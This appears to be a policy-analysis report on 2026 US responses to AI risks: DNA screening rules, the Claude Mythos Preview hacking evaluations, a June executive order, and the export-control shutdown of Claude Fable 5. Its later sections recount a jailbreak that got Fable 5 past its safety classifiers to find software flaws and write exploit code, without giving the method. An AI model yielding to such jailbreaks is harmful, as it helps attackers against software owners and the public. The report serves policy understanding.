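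AI was only one reason for the policy. It carries out a May 2025 order by Trump that dealt mainly with risky pathogen research and came amid a long dispute over whether Covid had escaped from a laboratory. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* notes that officials had 90 days to revise the rules. They missed the deadline by 15 months. Political interest in screening had also begun to rise before ChatGPT was released. Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions between 2006 and 2018 and 18 from September 2022 to January 2026, though their count includes letters, reports and bills that never passed.

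Scientists gave the November policy a qualified welcome. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays reactions from Science magazine. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has to run the system, would get the money for it. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology noted that the policy covers only researchers with federal funding. An estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Two bills in Congress could extend screening to the whole market, but neither had passed by mid-November.

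Other governments have also focused on DNA suppliers. In their October 2026 survey, Mehta and Hopkins describe British screening as voluntary. Most of the world has no screening policy. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers publicly show that they screen.

| Place | Measure | Who must comply | Status |
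|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy of November 2026 | Recipients of federal life-sciences money, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Taking effect in stages |
| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Nobody; it is voluntary | Published |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act | All sellers and manufacturers, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue | Adoption expected in 2027 |
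| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Private suppliers | Stalled |

### Why the labs escaped control

An obvious explanation is that nobody has died from a pathogen designed by AI. Biological attacks of any kind are very rare. In its summary of a workshop held there, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory acknowledges that this rarity has "no good explanation" and that experts have a clearer sense of risk than of any existing threat (LLNL, 2026).

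Earlier biological scares suggest that governments are more likely to impose controls when people have been harmed. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in late 2001, and by June 2002 Congress had passed a law requiring laboratories that held dangerous pathogens to register. Nobody was hurt when scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and the government did not issue its first guidance on DNA screening until 2010. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, describe that guidance as voluntary "best practice". The comparison is imperfect because the shock of 11 September also helped the 2002 law pass.

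However, Claude Mythos Preview had no known victims either, and concern about its hacking skill led within two months to an executive order that created a voluntary review for cyber risks but left biology out. The reason may be that an expert can show an official that an attack program works by running it on a test computer, while nobody can ethically test a new pathogen on people. Another difference, noted by Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, is that companies are themselves victims of cyberattacks and pay for defences, whereas a biological attack would mostly harm the public.

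A biological design also has to become a physical organism before it can hurt anyone. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call hands-on laboratory skill the critical remaining barrier, though a shrinking one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that how much a model helps depends on the user's expertise, access to a laboratory and the quality of screening. This gives officials a reasonable argument for waiting. Experts did make viruses from the designed genomes without drawing a response, but those viruses could not infect people, and the experts' success is poor evidence of what a beginner could do.

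The labs' own precautions explain less. Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their safeguards before any law required it, which may have made government action seem less urgent. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quotes the newsletter Transformer's complaint that humanity was "relying on the good graces of AI companies". But Anthropic had also withheld Mythos Preview on its own initiative, and the government stepped in anyway. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) also points out that company safeguards don't cover models that anyone can download and modify.

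The response probably focused on DNA suppliers because they were easier to regulate than AI developers. Screening software, industry standards and government guidance already existed, and the large suppliers wanted a rule that would also bind their cheaper competitors. A check on DNA orders works the same way whether the design came from a frontier lab, a free model or a textbook. AI controls would also have to cover university scientists, who expect to share their tools. When Google DeepMind restricted access to AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts protein structures, scientists protested in an open letter, and the company released the code and weights within six months.

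The DNA policy came late and left out privately funded buyers, which the convenience of its target cannot explain. Part of the reason is legal, since a president can attach conditions to federal grants but would probably need Congress to regulate every laboratory. The administration also preferred light regulation of AI, and its proposed national AI framework of March 2026 had no biological safeguards. Three months later, the administration made a limited exception for hacking. Officials apparently found the danger from hacking more immediate, and for biology they already had a measure that did not involve the AI labs.

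### What might change the response

Officials have not publicly named a result that would make them take control of AI labs because of biological risks. The July research policy gives the best indication of their threshold. Nextgov quotes the policy as generally allowing researchers to design a biological agent on a computer, but applying restrictions once they plan to make a dangerous one. By that standard, another set of predictions would probably change little, and officials would probably want to see a physical result.

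Researchers put more weight on who or what does the laboratory work. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues treat the gap between answering questions and having practical skill as the limit on what a non-state group can achieve. They warn that automated laboratories connected to AI could eventually create new pathogens without human involvement. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also lists automated laboratories among the near-term priorities. By this reasoning, the most persuasive demonstration would be a large, safe trial in which beginners using AI, or an automated laboratory working alone, completed work that normally requires trained people.

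OpenAI said in 2025 that it was not acceptable to "wait and see" whether a biological attack happened before choosing safeguards, according to BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology*. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the government to require biological tests before release, and incident reports afterwards, for models above set thresholds of computing power and biological capability.

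## Claude Mythos Preview and the June 2026 executive order

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too skilled at hacking for general release. President Trump had spent his first year back in office removing controls on AI, but eight weeks after the announcement he signed Executive Order 14409, which invites labs to show such models to the government early. Warnings about biological risks had never led the White House to act so fast. Labs can decline the invitation, however, and twelve days before signing the order Trump had refused to sign a version that differed mainly in giving officials more time.

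### What Anthropic measured

To break into a computer through its software, an attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the owner never allowed. Mythos Preview could do both with little human help. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

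*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested the model. Researchers placed a program in an environment cut off from the internet, asked the model to look for a flaw and left it to work. Another copy of the model then checked whether the flaw was real and important. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also gave the model such tasks in the evening and found a working exploit the next morning. Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to hack. The skill came from general progress in programming and reasoning, which suggested that other labs' models would soon have it too.

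The most direct comparison with an earlier model used flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed. Claude Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. The researchers also ran models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash on a scale of one to five. Opus 4.6 reached level three once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level five, full control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

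Outsiders could not check most of this because more than 99% of the flaws still had no fix, so Anthropic kept the details secret. It published cryptographic hashes of some findings so that it could later prove it had them. Security contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. That is reassuring about the quality of the reports, but the contractors were working for the company.

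### Tests from outside the company

The British government's AI Security Institute had its own access to Mythos Preview. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model solves puzzles by breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. No model could solve any puzzles at that level before April 2025.

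The second was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version finished the same simulation in six of ten attempts. The newer version also finished a second simulation, which no earlier model had completed, in three of ten attempts.

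Nobody defended the simulated networks, and the tests did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. The institute could not say how well the model would perform against a well-protected network.

Neither set of results shows whether the model was ahead of the existing trend. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compares Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The benchmarks mostly measure exploit writing, and Epoch calls the improvement in that skill a major advance. It counts as a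 capability jump, though a fairly modest one if the true lead is at the low end of the interval.

The evidence on finding flaws is mixed. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, so people were also searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The startup AISLE claims that some small, freely available models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic used as examples.

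The maintainers of curl, widely used software for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Mozilla was more impressed and compared the model with elite security researchers. Epoch thinks the model is better at finding flaws mostly because it raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying which flaws are serious. That could still matter a great deal, since people have to check every report before they fix anything.

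### The first six weeks

The first limit on access to the model was Anthropic's own decision and involved no government order. The company gave the model to the partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for repairing important software before other developers had equally capable models. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and more than 40 other organizations also got access. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, expected other companies to have similar systems within months, and freely downloadable Chinese models to match them in 12 to 18 months.

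Anthropic had been discussing the model's hacking abilities with officials before the public heard about it. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) relays a CNBC report that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned technology executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, a week before the announcement. *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026) describes a call in April, after a White House briefing had alarmed Vance, in which he told the heads of the largest AI companies that small-town banks, hospitals and water plants could not cope with the attacks such models might start. The two accounts list different participants, so they may describe separate calls. A year earlier, Vance had told a summit in Paris that the future would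 be won "by building" and not "by hand-wringing about safety".

On 7 April, the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the chief executives of several of the largest American banks at the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that they wanted the banks to take precautions against Mythos and models like it. Three days later Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said Anthropic had agreed to hold back a public release "until our officials have figured everything out". But Anthropic had presented the decision as its own.

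Amodei went to the White House on 17 April to meet Bessent and Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff. According to Axios' *Scoop: Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026), the Treasury and other agencies wanted access to the model, and the expected next step was to settle how they would work with it.

By early May the administration was restricting the model as well as trying to obtain it. Ramkumar and colleagues write that officials asked Anthropic to hold off on giving it to more companies. Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026) cites press reports that the White House went further and blocked the expansion, and calls this a kind of ad hoc licensing for a single model. The restriction was an informal version of step 3 on the scale of control, and stricter in practice than anything in the later order. It seems to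 have ended on 2 June, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organizations after several weeks of work with the government and others.

On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements with CAISI, the department's testing centre. The next day Hassett said on television that the White House was studying an order that would require new models that might create security risks to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before release. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a medicine off the market, so the comparison implied a mandatory licence. Wiles responded the same day with a post promising to empower "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy".

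### The signing that did not happen

The White House invited technology executives to watch Trump sign an order on 21 May, and some were already travelling when he cancelled the signing. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, had spoken to him shortly before, as had Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies both develop advanced models. Earlier that week, Sacks had reportedly indicated that he would not oppose voluntary testing. According to Kahn, who draws on Politico, he then warned Trump that the process would effectively become a licence, and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory. Semafor reports that the campaign also worked through sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council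 and in Vance's office. One source told Axios that the president "just hates regulation", so he may have needed little persuading.

Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, had both indicated that they supported the draft. The president also faced political pressure for something stronger. More than 60 Trump supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed a letter asking him to have powerful models tested and approved before release. In a Future of Life Institute poll of Republican voters, 79% favoured government testing before release and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threatened national security. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, but other surveys also found broad support for regulation.

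Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, revived the proposal. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration it could not put off an order forever, because their models kept getting more powerful. Officials worked through the weekend and met on Monday 1 June, and Sacks joined remotely. Trump approved a revised version that night and signed it the next day, without a ceremony.

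### What the order does

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* is mostly about defence. It gives several departments 30 days to start strengthening government computer systems. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can share newly found software flaws and coordinate repairs. The attorney general must prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

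The part of the order that concerns the labs gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design classified tests of hacking ability, which the director of the NSA would use to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". By the same date, agencies had to set up a voluntary scheme through which a lab can ask whether its model qualifies and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. The lab and the government would choose those partners together.

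The order's 30-day period runs up to a model's release to trusted partners. Several news reports, including WIRED's, describe it as running up to the public release, which may come much later. Had the order's timing applied to Mythos Preview, officials could have seen the model up to 30 days before the first Glasswing companies, while the public would have had no access.

*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) compares the signed text with the May draft. The lobbying firm BGR points out one further change, in the Commerce Department's role.

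| Subject | Draft of May | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for the government | Up to 90 days before release to other trusted partners | Up to 30 days before the same point |
| Participation by labs | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Mandatory licensing | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Commerce Department | Agencies consult the head of its standards institute | Agencies consult the secretary of commerce, through the head of the institute |

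The order creates a voluntary form of step 2 on the scale of control, review before release. It also creates a voluntary form of step 3, because officials help choose the first users. The order sets no penalty for labs that stay out. The administration also used export controls to have Claude Fable 5 taken offline later in June.

According to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the order probably won't change much in practice, because the main labs already let CAISI test their models. But CAISI's staff may not have access to classified information or the hacking expertise of the intelligence agencies. The order brings the NSA into the process and has its director decide which models matter. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies had fought over this, according to a Washington Post report that Kahn cites.

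### Why the weaker version won

The draft that Trump rejected had already ruled out mandatory approval before 21 May. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits that wording to Sacks and Ryan Baasch, the National Economic Council's deputy director. LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* relays a Politico account of three camps in the administration. Sacks wanted as few rules as possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth led a group that wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos because it feared foreign adversaries would use them as weapons. Wiles and Bessent favoured a voluntary first look, and the final order is closest to their position.

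The length of the government's early access remained in dispute. Giving officials a finished model for 90 days before release would hurt a lab commercially, because rivals released new models every few months. Some people in the industry had wanted only 14 days. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that Sacks called the reduction to 30 days a "game changer", because labs could now take part without delaying their releases. WIRED reports that Trump signed the order once he felt enough of the industry accepted the shorter period.

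Sacks also wrote, in a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, that officials had agreed to apply the scheme only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not to every new version. The order does not include this limit. It leaves the threshold to the NSA's director, who could set it lower.

It is debatable who won. Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly Vance's counsel, thinks Sacks delayed the order but "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes state control of AI, called its voluntary character a fiction. Cooksey seems right about the text. The labs that objected got a shorter delay, but the government still established that it would judge which models are dangerous.

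The companies' consent mattered so much partly because a voluntary scheme fails if the main labs refuse to join. A mandatory scheme would have needed a legal basis. Trump had revoked Biden's reporting rule, which rested on the Defense Production Act, so using the same law to impose a stricter duty would have been awkward for him. Congress had passed no other law he could have used.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

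The administration had treated Anthropic much more harshly two months before the company announced Mythos Preview. In February the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic make its models available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic would not give up its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, and negotiations failed. The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to comply. It also moved to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation that would cut the company off from military work and press the Pentagon's other suppliers to drop it.

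The two threats conflicted, since the first implied that Anthropic's models were too important to do without and the second implied that they were too risky to use. The first would have been step 5 on the scale of control, state direction of a lab's work, but the government did not carry it out. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Hegseth went ahead with the supply chain designation, which had never before been used against an American company, and that Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In March a federal judge, Rita Lin, blocked enforcement of Trump's instruction. In the week of the Mythos announcement, an appeals court declined to pause the Pentagon's designation while the case continued.

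The most coercive threat of early 2026 thus came from a quarrel over contract terms, not a new capability. The quarrel also makes later events harder to interpret. The White House restricted the spread of Mythos Preview but did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's programme for GPT-5.5, a model that Kahn describes as almost as capable. Lingering hostility to Anthropic could explain the difference, but so could a gap in the models' abilities, since Epoch found that the version of Mythos Preview given to Glasswing partners was much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits.

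Most of the response does not look like a continuation of the Pentagon feud, however. Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence at the April meeting as a sign that the worry was about the banking system, because the Federal Reserve had no part in the feud. Both sides had tried to keep the dispute separate before the meeting on 17 April. Sacks, who had often accused Anthropic of scaremongering, said its warning about hacking was "more on the real side".

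### Other possible causes

The White House may have been preparing an AI security policy anyway. In *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, Axios quotes a source who said that the national cyber director's office had been working on a testing framework before the release of Mythos. But under that framework, the Pentagon would have tested only models that federal, state and local governments planned to use. The earlier work probably helped officials produce a draft in a few weeks, as the policy-window theory would predict, but it does not explain why the draft also covered private releases.

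Banks were another influence. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reports that Bessent took a larger role in AI policy after financial institutions warned that advanced models could endanger the systems the Federal Reserve uses to move money between banks. The main one, Fedwire, carried more than $283 trillion in transfers in the first quarter of 2026. The banks had raised similar concerns for years, and models like Mythos made those concerns more pressing. This helps explain why the Treasury got the clearinghouse even though other departments had more experience with software flaws.

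Anthropic's conduct is the hardest cause to separate from the model's capability. The company measured the danger, announced it, withheld the model and briefed the officials who then responded. It also stood to gain from looking indispensable to a government that was trying to blacklist it. One US official complained to Axios that the company was using "this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government". If Anthropic had quietly released the same model with a few safeguards, officials might have taken months to notice what it could do.

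But the British tests and Epoch's analysis would not have supported a mere sales pitch. OpenAI also limited access to its own most advanced hacking model within weeks, so the worry did not depend on Anthropic's word alone. Most plausibly, a real advance in exploit writing started the response, and Anthropic sped it up by publicizing the advance. Earlier plans, the banks and the views of a few advisers then determined the order's contents.

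### The government as a customer

Some of the officials who worried about Mythos Preview also wanted to use it. *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (Axios, 19 April 2026) cited two sources who said the NSA was already using the model. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was then arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and neither the NSA nor Anthropic responded to its questions. But the claim is plausible, because a model that finds unknown flaws is useful both for protecting government networks and for spying on foreign ones.

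Demand extended beyond the NSA. Another official told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's products, and by early May the White House was drafting guidance to help agencies get around the designation. The June order also tells officials to help agencies, state and local authorities, rural hospitals and community banks get access to defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

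This demand gave Anthropic some protection. In February the administration was trying to force Anthropic out of government work, but by April parts of the administration were negotiating for the company's newest product. A government that depends on a lab's models has less reason to shut the lab down but more reason to insist on early access to the models and a say in who else gets them. The order provides for both on a voluntary basis.

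## The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline, June 2026

Executive Order 14409 gave officials no power to stop a lab from releasing a model. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export law instead, and Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch. The department lifted the restriction 18 days later. Officials had acted on a report from Amazon that a safeguard had failed, rather than on a new capability as in April.

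### The launch and the warning

Anthropic released two models on Tuesday 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work, and Claude Fable 5 went to everyone else. They were the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards. The most important were classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. To leave a margin for error, Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too. It warned at launch that someone would probably get past them eventually.

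A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the coming release several times and heard no objection. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), a Financial Times report carried in The Irish Times, says that agencies within the Commerce Department, which later imposed the ban, had tested Fable 5 and approved it for launch.

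Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to its models. After Fable 5 launched, Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model past its safeguards. They used it to make the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The researchers reported their findings to Anthropic first.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the finding reached the government almost by accident. On Thursday 11 June, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including other labs' models. (The Financial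 Times dates Jassy's conversations to Friday.) *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. It is unclear whether Jassy expected the government to restrict a company in which Amazon had invested so much money.

### Friday 12 June

One official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that on a call at 1 p.m. Washington time, the government cited a "national security threat", gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and provided no further details. The models were still online when the deadline passed.

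Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also phoned Anthropic's Dario Amodei that day. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Lutnick called at Trump's direction and warned that export controls were coming. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Amodei realized that the models would have to go offline and called back that night. Lutnick replied that this was the goal. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

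The two sides still disagree about much of what led to the letter. The administration's case appears mainly in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, which also quote sources close to the company.

| Disputed point | Administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| The launch | Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released Fable 5 anyway | The government explicitly approved the release |
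| The first response | The company brushed off the government's concerns | Officials gave no details, only a demand to take Fable 5 down |
| Fixing the flaw | Anthropic took the position that there was no real issue and it would do nothing | It never refused to fix anything |
| The June executive order | Anthropic failed to honour it, although Fable 5 was its first test case | It had worked with the government on testing before the launch |

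Nearly all of these claims come from unnamed people with an interest in the outcome, but David Sacks gave the government's version under his own name. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) summarizes a Saturday post in which he wrote that Amodei had called the jailbreak a minor risk and refused to fix it.

### How a ban on foreigners shut out Americans

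Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Lutnick's letter therefore applied to foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, as well as to customers abroad. Anthropic already blocked users in China, but it had no reliable way to check everyone else's nationality in real time. Because the order took effect immediately, the company shut both models down worldwide. Its older models stayed available.

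The order's legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick cited a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department often sends private letters like this one to chip exporters, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but it had never applied one so broadly, and it did not explain why it had singled out Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had long advised companies that using software remotely is not an export, and a bill in Congress would have given it power over remote access. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", but Rozenshtein (2026), in *A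 Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the authority plausible. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

### Eighteen days of talks

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. That weekend Tom Brown, a co-founder, spoke several times with Lutnick and with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The company was due to meet Commerce officials on Monday, and by Tuesday the talks had ended without a deal. According to press accounts quoted by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. Many security experts think this is impossible with current methods, so Anthropic could not have promised it honestly. On Wednesday Amodei and Trump attended the same discussion at the G7 summit in France, where Sam Altman of OpenAI sat beside Trump.

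The talks then became more technical. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA judged its first changes inadequate. Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognize Amazon's technique and says the classifier blocks it in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 now also rejects harmless programming requests more often, and these go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

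On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. His second letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to more than 100 approved American companies and federal agencies, including their foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed offline even though it had stronger safeguards, presumably because anyone could use it. The heads of various agencies approved the changes one by one, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

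The new classifier may not be the only reason the ban ended. In an open letter, cybersecurity experts had asked the government to reconsider. European officials had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, and some European lawmakers described Washington's power to turn them off as a "kill switch". The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that several outlets attributed the reversal to industry criticism and fear of foreign competition, but that this is their analysis, not an official explanation.

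### What Anthropic promised

Lutnick's letter of 30 June, which Reuters saw, set three conditions. As Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, relays them, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic's own announcement is more detailed:

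- Stronger filters: the new classifier, and a team to watch for reports of serious jailbreaks around the clock.
- Early access: designated officials can test models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before a broad release. Anthropic's staff will work alongside them.
- Information sharing: the company will tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show it reports on threats before publishing them.
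- Joint work: Anthropic will set up teams for shared research priorities and provide computing power for government tests.
- Common standards: it will help to develop a voluntary security and testing standard for all frontier labs.

Some of this was not new, since Anthropic had worked with the government on testing before release for nearly two years and the June executive order already provided for early access. The promises on research staff and computing power go further. Lutnick also kept the right to bring back the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments, which is a larger change because the company had agreed to its earlier tests with CAISI without any such threat.

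Anthropic also had commercial reasons to settle. It had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, after investors valued it at $965 billion. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the risk of another shutdown could have hurt those plans. But the company still argued that any power to block a model should come from a law with clear and fair procedures, applied equally to every lab.

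### GPT-5.6 goes to approved customers

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, its most capable model so far, but did not release it to the public. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had shown officials what the model could do, and the officials had asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. The government approved each of the roughly 20 partners, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) reports that OpenAI suggested names and officials gave feedback.

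The arrangement resembles the scheme in the June order, but officials were using it informally before agencies had set it up.

Nobody had publicly reported a jailbreak of Sol. OpenAI described Sol as its best model yet for cybersecurity, competitive with Mythos Preview on one benchmark. In tests on browser software, it found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. The government therefore seems to have made its request because of the model's capability rather than a failed safeguard.

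OpenAI called its participation voluntary, but it agreed two weeks after the government had shut down a rival's models. It also wrote that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". On 3 July the model was still on hold, and OpenAI was having daily technical discussions with officials. A wider release followed. Axios' *Three big AI trends collide* puts "voluntary" in quotation marks when describing the delay.

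### Why officials acted

A jailbreak of Fable 5 would hardly have reached the president without the fear of hacking that Mythos Preview had created in April. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). The letter also covered Mythos 5, which had few users and was not the model Amazon had jailbroken. But officials had known about these hacking abilities for months and still let Fable 5 launch. The fear outlasted the ban. On 30 June, the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons.

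The jailbreak explains the timing much better. Officials acted about a day after Jassy's call, and the controls ended once Anthropic had blocked the technique. It is harder to see why such a limited finding led to a worldwide shutdown. When Anthropic repeated the tests, three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5 from its smallest line, could write the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

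Anthropic had shared the report with Moussouris and had an interest in playing it down, but the experts who signed the open letter also said that other leading models had the same weakness. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a congressional hearing in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, but when asked about that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI's view of the original safeguards is hard to reconcile with an emergency ban.

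The two sides may also have been using different standards. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes between restricting a model because it adds to what attackers can already do and restricting it because it has a sensitive ability. Anthropic's defence relied on the first standard, under which the ban achieved little. Under the second standard, even a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards could be alarming, because those safeguards restricted access to the full abilities of Mythos. Hoefer notes that the second standard could eventually cover nearly every frontier model. Officials avoided that conclusion by telling Axios that other labs' models did not pass the bar set by Mythos.

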